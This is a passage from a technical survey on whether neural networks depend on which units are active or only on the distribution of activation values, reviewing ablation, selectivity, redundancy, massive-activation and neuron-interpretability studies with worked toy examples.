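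The result held for other optimizers and loss functions. It even held roughly for sigmoid units, which Davel and colleagues counted as on when their output was above 0.5. With these units, though, the continuous classifier was slightly better in the deeper layers. Batch normalisation and other sources of noise during training generally raised the perplexity. Modern image networks usually include such noise, so their patterns may be less uniform within a class.

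### Patterns that identify a class the network has not learned

On-off patterns can contain a lot of class information even if the network has learned nothing about the classes. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* demonstrates this with points in a plane that belong to seven classes, arranged as crescents, rings and blobs. Identifying a point's class takes 2.639 bits on average. The experimenters trained some networks on the correct labels and others on randomly shuffled ones. They estimated how many bits the on-off patterns of all three hidden layers provided about the true class of 2,000 new points.

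| Units per hidden layer | Training labels | Information in patterns | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 1.949 bits | 97.9% |
| 5 | Shuffled | 1.411 bits | 19.6% |
| 25 | Correct | 2.535 bits | 99.5% |
| 25 | Shuffled | 2.433 bits | 15.9% |

In the wide network, shuffling the labels removed only about 0.1 bits from the patterns, but accuracy fell to near chance. The network had not learned the shuffled labels either, since it predicted only 22.5% of them correctly.

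The on-off patterns divide the plane into small regions, with one pattern for each region. Points that are close together usually belong to the same class, so knowing a point's region is usually enough to know its class. Similarly, if you lay a fine grid over a map, you can usually identify a point's country from its grid square, even if the grid lines don't follow any borders.

Part of the 2.433 bits may also come from the estimation method. The wide network trained on shuffled labels produced about 490 different patterns for the 2,000 points, or about four points per pattern. A pattern that occurs only once appears to determine its class perfectly, because no other point has that pattern. The problem is worse with more patterns. In networks with 50 units per layer, 10,000 MNIST images produced up to 9,997 patterns, and the estimate was close to its maximum regardless of what the network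 had learned.

He and colleagues' networks also gave almost every image its own pattern, so such an estimate would be meaningless for them. Their nearest-neighbour accuracies are better evidence, because the method classifies new images correctly only if similar patterns share a class. Untrained networks did poorly, which suggests that this similarity is at least partly learned. A network trained on shuffled labels would be a useful further control. Jung and colleagues' experiment is less open to the objection, because the later layers had to produce the right answer with their existing weights.

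The table also contains evidence that activation sizes matter in narrow networks. Fano's inequality implies that 97.9% accuracy on seven classes requires at least about 2.44 bits of class information. The on-off patterns of the narrow network trained on correct labels provided only 1.949 bits, so about half a bit must have come from the sizes of the activations. This agrees with Davel and colleagues, whose discrete classifier tended to do badly in narrow layers. A network with few units has few patterns, so it has to use graded values. But those values still belong to particular units, so this is not evidence for the distribution hypothesis.

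### Classifying from the values alone

A matching test for value distributions would fit a classifier to the sorted activations, the length of the activation vector or the number of active units. The studies of on-off patterns were not designed to do this. Kumar and Najan's two rules for predicting a network's answers without unit identity came closer, but they were fixed formulas, whereas a trained classifier could learn which differences between classes are most useful.

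High accuracy in such a test would be hard to interpret. Suppose a late layer has 100 units and every image of a class gives the same on-off pattern, which is close to what Davel and colleagues found. Suppose also that there are ten equally common classes, and that each unit has an even chance of being on for each class, independently across units and classes. Each class would then have about 50 active units, with a standard deviation of 5, and many classes would differ in this number by chance. A classifier given only the number of active units would be right about 79% of the time on average. It would do even better if given the sorted activation values, since two classes with the same number of active units would rarely have exactly the same values.

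Yet the readout of this layer might depend entirely on which units are active, and fail if someone permuted them. The sorted values identify the class only because each class produces nearly the same vector every time. Low accuracy would be more informative, because if a capable classifier could identify the class from a late layer's on-off patterns but not from its sorted values, that would be strong evidence against the distribution hypothesis. In earlier layers, vectors vary more within a class, so a values-only classifier would have fewer accidental differences to rely on, and high accuracy would be more informative than in a late layer.

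### When the number of active units is enough

In the spiking networks of *Rare Events, Real Signals*, a count was nearly enough to predict a neuron's firing. The main network, a version of ResNet-18, had 72.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The experimenters presented each of 10,000 test images four times, which gave 40,000 fire-or-silent responses for each neuron.

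For each target neuron, they searched the previous layer for neurons that fired at the same moments more often than expected by chance. To estimate chance, they shifted the recordings in time by random amounts, 150 times for each pair. The neurons that passed this test formed the target's input group. The target was usually silent when few of its group fired, and its firing rose steeply once roughly 5% to 16% of the group fired together. This response curve resembles a ReLU, with the number of active inputs in place of the weighted sum.

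Knowing which members of the group had fired, not just how many, only slightly improved predictions of the target's firing. This was true for all four kinds of classifier trained and all three pairs of layers examined.

Earlier recordings from mouse visual cortex gave a similar result. Neurons in an upper layer of the cortex (layer 2/3) began to respond when about 13% of their input group in layer 4 fired together. Their responses depended on how many neurons in the group were active, not on which ones.

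All of this is consistent with the identity hypothesis, because the experimenters had already used identity to choose the group. In the six-unit code described earlier, two of units 1 to 3 are active for cats and one for trucks, so the number active in that group is enough to identify the class, and knowing which ones are active adds nothing. But the number active among all six units is always three, so the count is useful only after someone has chosen the right group.

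Likewise, a weighted sum with equal weights ignores differences among the units it includes, but it must include the right units. In the spiking network, this depended on how the weights were arranged. When the experimenters shuffled the weights within each layer, the characteristic relation between count and firing disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups.

The counts were also related to class. In the last layer, the neurons most informative about class responded more reliably to images of their preferred class, or of classes with a similar meaning, when more of their input group fired. But each neuron had its own group and its own preferred class, so identifying what an image showed would again require knowing which group was active.

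### What overall values reveal besides class

The overall level of activation can carry information about something other than class. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, found that it varies with the number of objects in a picture. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, with one output unit per class. They made pictures with one to seven objects and measured the output units' activations relative to the strongest response.

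The average activation rose with the number of objects, including when all the objects belonged to the same class and when their total area stayed roughly constant. Photographs of natural scenes gave the same result, with 4,000 pictures for each number of objects. An untrained AlexNet did not show the pattern.

In this layer, unit identity and the distribution of values can provide different information about the same picture. By design, the unit with the highest value indicates the class. Pictures of one dog and one truck could have the same sorted values with a different unit at the top. If the first picture showed seven dogs instead of one, the sorted values could change while the top unit stayed the same.

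The rise in average activation does not show that the average for a single picture is enough to estimate the number of objects. Wu and colleagues estimated the number by training a small network on 61 of the 1,000 output units, chosen because their activation either rose steadily with the number of objects (48 units) or fell (13 units). This decoder therefore also used unit identity. When two new pictures differed by three objects, it identified the one with more objects about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

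The highest and lowest values in each layer can also help detect unfamiliar input, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, recorded the largest and smallest values entering each activation function layer, regardless of which units produced them, which would give 40 numbers per image for a network with 20 such layers. They then measured how far these numbers were from their averages on training images, accounting for how the numbers usually vary together.

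A second method measured the distance from an image's last-layer activation vector to the nearest vectors from the training images. This method keeps track of which unit produced each value, but Rajasekaran and colleagues first rescaled every vector to the same length, which removes its overall size. COMBOOD adds this method's score to the first method's. The table shows how well each method separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the method scored the unfamiliar image as less familiar, so guessing would give 50. The scores in the extreme-values column appear to be based only on the largest and smallest values in each layer.

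| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Extreme values | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to training images | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to training images | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet | Similar to training images | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
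| ImageNet | Very different | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

The extreme values were most useful for images very unlike the training set. For a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of house numbers, they scored 99.67, compared with 92.67 for nearest neighbours. They were much weaker for unfamiliar images that resembled the training set, whose differences from it are more like those between classes.

Rajasekaran and colleagues found that, across familiar images, the distribution of each layer's largest value had a single peak, as did the distribution of its smallest. They did not try to identify classes from these extremes. If classes had very different extremes, the distributions might have had several peaks, but a single peak could still hide smaller differences between classes. The extremes are also only two of the many values in a layer, so the rest of the values might separate classes better.

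## Removing units and measuring the loss

Researchers can also test whether unit identity matters by removing units from a trained network, which is called ablation. They set a unit's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the network performs. If only the distribution of values mattered, removing one set of units should reduce performance about as much as removing another set with the same values.

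The night and day layer meets this expectation. Removing any one of its four units causes the readout to misclassify a quarter of the day photographs, because each unit holds the 6 in a quarter of them. The readout still classifies every night photograph correctly.

In the cat and truck layer, removing units 1 and 2 leaves every cat with a score of zero for both classes and doesn't harm the classification of trucks. Removing units 3 and 4 does the reverse. Over all photographs, the two pairs hold the same values equally often, and removing either pair leaves half the photographs with tied scores. We therefore can't use overall accuracy to tell the pairs apart, although they matter for different classes. A good test has to measure the loss for each class separately and compare sets of units that hold similar values.

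### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most strongly to one class are also the ones a network needs most. They studied three networks: a fully connected one for MNIST, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet with 50 layers for ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated a class selectivity index:

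selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates it.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero, left the rest of the network as trained, and measured how much its error on test images grew. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying networks through their most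 selective units may be misleading.

A weak link between selectivity and importance is not evidence against the identity hypothesis. Unit 1 of the cat and truck layer has a selectivity of 1, yet removing it causes no errors, because the cats can still be identified from unit 2. In the six-unit code described earlier, each unit has a selectivity of only 1/3, but removing unit 1 leaves two thirds of the cats tied. The less selective unit is more important, even though both layers encode class purely in which units are active.

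### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in single classes. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

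For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point. Some of the losses in single classes could be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues took the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit, and each class had only 200 test images. For comparison, they rotated the layer's activation vectors at random, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the vectors back, which removes a random combination of units instead of a single unit. The worst-hit class, picked in the same way, generally lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. Class information therefore lines up with individual units to some extent, which the distances and angles between class means could not have shown.

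Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the most affected class. They also trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class's accuracy would drop most when the unit was removed. The classifier chose among 365 classes and was right for 38% of the units in two other AlexNets.

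In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 network trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all the others. They used training images for the ranking, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images without retraining it. The table shows the results for ski resorts. Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second.

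| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units left its two-way accuracy at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

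These results are strong evidence for the identity hypothesis. Without the 20 units, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy across all classes hardly changed. Under the pure distribution hypothesis, every unit is equally likely to hold any of the values, so no set of 20 units would matter so much more to one class than to the rest.

Bau and colleagues did not match the values of the units they removed. They found that a class's important units mostly become more active for that class, so the 20 units may have unusually high values in pictures of ski resorts. But if those units are high for ski resorts and not for most other scenes, the class can already be identified from which units are active.

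Other classes also depend on the 20 units most important for ski resorts, and each class has its own combination of shared units. Listing the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes gives 7,300 entries for 512 units, so the average unit is among the 20 most important for about 14 classes.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit shows only how much a finished network has come to depend on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place, so they changed the selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

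loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were as follows:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at α = 0 |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level reduced accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

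The networks might have kept the same class information but moved it from single units into weighted combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum, averaged over the network, fell as they penalised selectivity more. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some combinations of units just before the readout still distinguished the classes about as well as without the penalty.

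A network can depend on which units are active without having any selective units. Suppose each of four units is on for half the cats and half the trucks. For cats, units 1 and 2 are always both on or both off, while exactly one of units 3 and 4 is on. For trucks, units 3 and 4 always match, while exactly one of units 1 and 2 is on. Every unit has a selectivity of zero. Half the images in each class activate one unit and the other half activate three, so the sorted values give no information about the class. A later layer could still identify the class by checking which pair matches. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that relations between units may separate the classes in a similar way in their networks.

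But the distribution hypothesis can also explain low selectivity. In the earlier example, one class produces (4, 0, 0, 0) in any order and the other produces (1, 1, 1, 1), so every unit averages 1 for both classes. Permuting the units of a low-selectivity network while keeping its readout fixed could distinguish the two explanations.

### When any random subset will do

Zhou and colleagues found that removing ten well-chosen units lowered accuracy on a class by over 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Other studies have found that a small random selection of units can do nearly as well as the whole layer, which might seem to suggest that it doesn't matter which units a network uses.

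Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, and fitted a new readout to that subset for a different set of images. With 20% of the 2,048 units in a ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Results varied little between random subsets of the same size. The table shows the share of units they could discard at random and still reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. ViT S-16 is a transformer for images, and the last two columns give results for photographs of flowers and pets.

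| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The redundancy depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer, it needed nearly all of them. A few classes accounted for most of the accuracy lost by discarding units.

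Random subsets can be interchangeable even in a layer that encodes class entirely in which units are active. In a layer of 200 units, for example, 100 might have the value 1 for cats and 0 for trucks, and the other 100 the reverse. The sorted values are then the same for both classes. A random subset of ten units almost always includes some of each kind (only about one subset in 650 does not), and a new readout fitted to it can classify every photograph. But the readout's weights depend on which kind each of the ten units is. The same readout applied unchanged to another ten units would have about half its weights on the wrong kind of unit, and on average it would do no better than chance.

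Nanda and colleagues fitted a new readout to every subset, so their results show that class information is spread widely over the units, but not that the units play the same role. Even a fixed readout can stay accurate after many units are removed. For example, if the original readout in the 200-unit layer added up the cat units for one score and the truck units for the other, it would still be right with almost any ten units left, as long as each unit kept its own weights.

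A similar test on face recognition did not refit a readout. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) took a network trained to recognise 58,020 people and tested it on about 22,000 images of 3,531 people. They compared pairs of images using random subsets of the 512 units in the top layer. They measured how often two images of the same person produced more similar activations than two images of different people, so guessing would score 0.5.

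| Units used | Score |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

Across images, 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value, so each unit contributed something different. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's values. Chance alone would give about 16%, because there were so many people and only about six images of each.

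Parde and colleagues fitted no readout for this test, but the test still used unit identity. They used the same subset of units for both images in a pair, and comparing two activation vectors means comparing each unit's value in one image with its value in the other. Shuffling the values differently for each image would destroy this match.

Other information in the same layer needed many more units. A readout of all 512 units classified gender correctly for 91.1% of images, and accuracy fell steadily with smaller subsets. Another readout estimated face direction to within about 7 degrees, but with 32 units it was no better than chance. How redundant a layer seems therefore depends on which information is being read from it.

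### Very large activations

In many networks, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Researchers call these massive activations and have studied them mostly in language models, where they occur in the running total to which each layer adds its output. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues also found them in image classifiers (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). They set the largest activations to zero in three networks and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. The table gives accuracy at classifying images for the first network and at predicting the next piece of text for the other two.

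| Network | Activations set to zero | Unchanged network | Largest zeroed | Random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, an image transformer | 4 | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 4 | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| Pythia 160M, a language model | 6 | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |

In some networks, the positions of the largest activations are related to class. Fahradyan and colleagues examined the input to the last layer of a network with 200 units per layer, trained on MNIST. They show seven images from each of three classes. The images within each class produced large activations in the same positions, and these positions differed between classes.

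In large language models, by contrast, massive activations stay in fixed positions and are typically the same whatever the input, according to earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues review. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the three positions with the largest activations in a 51-million-parameter language model were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. Chance during training partly determines which positions these are. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed had no top-three positions in common. In one of these runs, the eventual top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

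A value that is the same for every input carries no information about the input, even if the network depends on it. The earlier work found that setting massive activations to zero did serious harm, but setting them to their average made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, however, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, which is often inactive, but a very unusual one for a unit whose activation is always enormous. A large loss after zeroing a unit can therefore occur because the network needs a constant there, even if the unit doesn't help identify the class.

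### Matching the values removed

In their comparison, Fahradyan and colleagues match the number of activations removed but not their values. Zeroing the four largest activations changes the value distribution far more than zeroing four ordinary ones, so both hypotheses predict that it will do more harm.

Studies that pick out units for a particular function often don't compare them with random units that have similar activations. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) identified the 5% of units in a code-writing language model that responded most distinctively to each of 16 elements of the Python language. For 14 of the 16 elements, zeroing that element's 7,373 units did more harm than zeroing random sets of the same size. The median difference was equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about 1.5, while for the keyword "try" it was equivalent to dividing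 by about 380. However, the random sets were not chosen to have activations similar to those of the selected units.

The difference between chosen and random units can also be small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes a test of the 1% of units most responsive to grammar in several language models. Replacing these units' activations with an average value reduced accuracy on grammar questions by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units.

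Accounting for how much a removal changes the activations can reverse a result. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines features, which are patterns of activation that a second network learns to pick out from the first. Removing rarely active features had about 0.7 times the effect of removing similar features from an untrained second network. Relative to how much each removal changed the activations, the effect was about 1.7 times that of removing the untrained network's features.

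In other cases, the difference remains after matching. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that respond to a single token (a word or part of a word) with randomly chosen features of similar magnitude at the same places in the text. Removing the single-token features damaged the model's predictions more, even among the quarter with the weakest activations. Magnitude alone can't explain this result, but the result concerns learned features, which usually combine many units.

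McClendon and colleagues found that the apparently special role of massive activations was largely an effect of their size. They enlarged the largest activation in their 51-million-parameter model and continued training, which removed 73% of the resulting excess in the overall size of the activation vector. When they instead enlarged the top 16 activations together by an equivalent amount, training removed 71%. It removed only about 20% when they enlarged a small, randomly chosen activation, and this comparison had at first made the largest activation look unique.

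Such a comparison requires other activations of similar size, and some networks have none. In Pythia-410m at the end of training, the few largest activations were roughly 17 times the size of the next largest. An experimenter could instead swap the largest values with those of randomly chosen units and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The distribution of values at that layer would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from changing which units hold them.

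## What the results mean for interpreting single units

If moving the largest values onto other units made accuracy collapse, this could show that the network depends on which units are active, but it would not show that people can understand the network one unit at a time. For that, single units, rather than combinations of units, would also have to be the right parts to study, and they would need to have meanings people can name, such as "snow" or "truck".

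Any of these claims can be true without the others. In the six-unit code described earlier, the class depends on which units are active, but the natural parts are two groups of three units. A unit might be important to the network without matching any concept people have a word for. Another might respond only to trucks, and so be easy to name, but produce output that later layers do not use.

### Rotating a two-unit code

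Suppose a layer has two units and no activation function, so its values can be negative. Every cat photograph produces the activations (2.5, 0) and every truck photograph produces (0, 2.5). The readout's weights for each class equal that class's vector, so each class has its own unit.

If we rotate both vectors by about 16 degrees and rotate the readout's weights to match, cats give (2.4, 0.7) and trucks give (−0.7, 2.4). The scores and distances stay the same, but both units now help to represent both classes. The table shows the effect of swapping the two units' values without changing the readout.

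| Layer | Photograph | Cat and truck scores before swap | Cat and truck scores after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | Cat | 6.25 and 0 | 0 and 6.25 |
| One unit per class | Truck | 0 and 6.25 | 6.25 and 0 |
| Rotated | Cat | 6.25 and 0 | 3.36 and 5.27 |
| Rotated | Truck | 0 and 6.25 | 5.27 and −3.36 |

Swapping the two units makes both networks misclassify every photograph. A random permutation of two units swaps them half the time, so both networks average 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

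With some rotated codes, the network can still classify some classes correctly after the units are swapped. After a rotation of 45 degrees, for example, cats would give (1.77, 1.77), which a swap doesn't change. This is unlikely in a wide layer. With 512 units, a random permutation usually leaves a class's vector almost uncorrelated with its readout weights, whether each class has its own unit or the code has been randomly rotated.

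A permutation test can therefore reject the distribution hypothesis, but it can't distinguish a code of single units from a code of combinations. Removing units is more informative here. As described earlier, removing a real unit generally harmed the worst-hit class more than removing a random combination of units did.

### Whether separate networks learn the same units

If a network's units were an arbitrary choice of axes, two networks trained from different random starts would rarely learn the same units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for matching units in four networks based on AlexNet, each of which classified about 59% of ImageNet validation images correctly. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

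Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none. The table shows the share of units whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

| Convolutional layer | Units without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit can lack a match even when both networks learned the same things. One network might represent faces with six units and the other with five, which would leave one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit's activations from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, which has 96 units, each prediction used an average of 4.7 units, and the error rose from 0.170 without the penalty to 0.235 with it. In the second layer, which has 256 units, each prediction used an average of 2.5 units, and the error rose only from 0.372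 to 0.392.

If the two networks' layers had been random rotations of each other, each prediction would have needed most of the units. Li and colleagues conclude that the first two layers mix single-unit codes with codes spread over a few units. In the later three layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand. The question is therefore most open in those layers, which are closer to the class scores.

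The units' average activations over all the images varied considerably within each network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks. Separately trained networks can therefore have very similar collections of average values even when many of their units do not match. This similarity is not evidence for the distribution hypothesis, because each average combines images from all 1,000 classes.

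Correlations don't show whether one network could use another's units. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. They used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks that classified about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They placed a connecting layer between the two halves and optimised it for the task. In one version this layer could only reorder and rescale the units, and in another it could form any weighted sums of them.

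Joining the networks by only reordering and rescaling units reduced accuracy by less than about 10% at most of the layers tested. Many units must therefore have had usable counterparts in the other network. But arbitrary weighted sums of units worked noticeably better, so the two networks' units were not simply reordered copies of each other.

Godfrey and colleagues also transformed the incoming weights of a single layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The networks recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling of the layer's units than from a random rotation. The next layer's weights can't fully undo a rotation after ReLU.

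Single units are usually easier to interpret than random combinations of units, but this advantage depends on the activation function. When Godfrey and colleagues examined two image networks at a point with no activation function, rotating the activations did not reduce the share of interpretable units. Evidence that single units are good parts to interpret in a ReLU layer therefore doesn't carry over to a language model's running total, which no activation function acts on directly.

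### The cost of giving a feature to another unit

Even if single units are the right parts to interpret, a label such as "unit 212 detects trucks" applies only to one trained network. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start may put the truck feature in another unit. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* calls neurons identifiable if the same features end up in the same neurons in every training run.

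To study this, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues measure how large a unit's trainable weights have to be for it to compute a given feature. The cost of feature h for unit i is

cost_i(h) = the smallest ‖w‖ for which unit i computes h

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared trainable weights. The cost depends only on the inputs that the layer actually receives, so it doesn't matter what the unit would compute on others. Training tends to favour small weights, and so it tends to give a feature to the unit that can compute it most cheaply.

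In an ordinary fully connected layer, learning a given feature takes the same size of weight change in every unit, so a compensated permutation leaves the total change the same. Some designs break this symmetry by fixing or removing certain weights. Suppose unit 1 has a fixed weight of 1 on the first of two inputs, unit 2 has a fixed weight of 1 on the second, and training can add to any of the weights. If a feature needs the weights (1, 0), unit 1 already has them. Unit 2 starts from (0, 1) and has to add (1, −1), a change of size √2, or about 1.41. Training would therefore tend to give this feature to unit 1 every time.

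However, if the two inputs are always equal, a weight on one has the same effect as a weight on the other. Both units can then compute the feature equally well, so nothing favours unit 1. Bürgin and colleagues prove that this can happen in real layers when their inputs vary in only a few directions, even if the design treats every unit differently.

The analysis shows when a label can carry over from one training run to the next. It doesn't show whether single units are the right parts to study, because it assumes that each unit computes one particular feature.

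### Testing which units carry class differences

Anyone who searches hundreds of units for the ones most related to a class will find some that look related only by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a procedure to control this risk. CUTTIE arranges a layer's units in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, single units at the bottom and strongly correlated units close together.

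CUTTIE tests whether each group of units has information about class differences that the rest of the layer lacks, starting with the largest groups. It predicts both the class differences and the group's values from the remaining units, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. If they are, it tests the smaller groups within that group. CUTTIE multiplies the p-value for a group of k units in a layer of M units by M/k, so a single unit among 100 needs an unadjusted p-value of 0.0005 or less to be significant at the 5% level. This keeps the chance of any false selection in the layer at about 5%.

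In simulations with 32 units, CUTTIE kept to this error rate. Selecting units by largest average value picked at least one uninformative unit in almost every run.

The experimenters then applied CUTTIE to a convolutional network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. To find units the network uses, they tested each unit's estimated contribution to the predictions instead of its activation. CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units. Most of the selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type, and several matched DNA patterns already known to matter in that type. Like the units that mattered most for ski resorts, these specialised units support the identity hypothesis.

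A unit that CUTTIE doesn't select may still carry class information. In the cat and truck layer, any one of the four units reveals the class, so no group smaller than the whole layer adds information to the remaining units, and CUTTIE could select only the whole layer. Selecting a unit also doesn't prove that its identity matters. In the four-pixel network, each unit adds information to the other three, because it still helps to determine the class when they are off, even though it makes no difference which unit is active.

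### The debate over neurons in language models

The recent argument about single units is over whether the neurons in a language model's fully connected blocks are good parts to analyze and have meanings people can name, not whether it matters which neurons are active.

The case against interpreting single neurons rests largely on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share them. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) notes that this sharing can undermine explanations of single neurons. Many researchers have therefore studied learned features instead, like those in the ablation studies above.

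Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

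In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak activations one considers. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

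*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some combined unrelated roles.

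AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

A convincing description of a unit is weaker evidence without a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a faulty analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Applying the same labelling method to an untrained network would show how many of the trained network's labels reflect something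 it learned.

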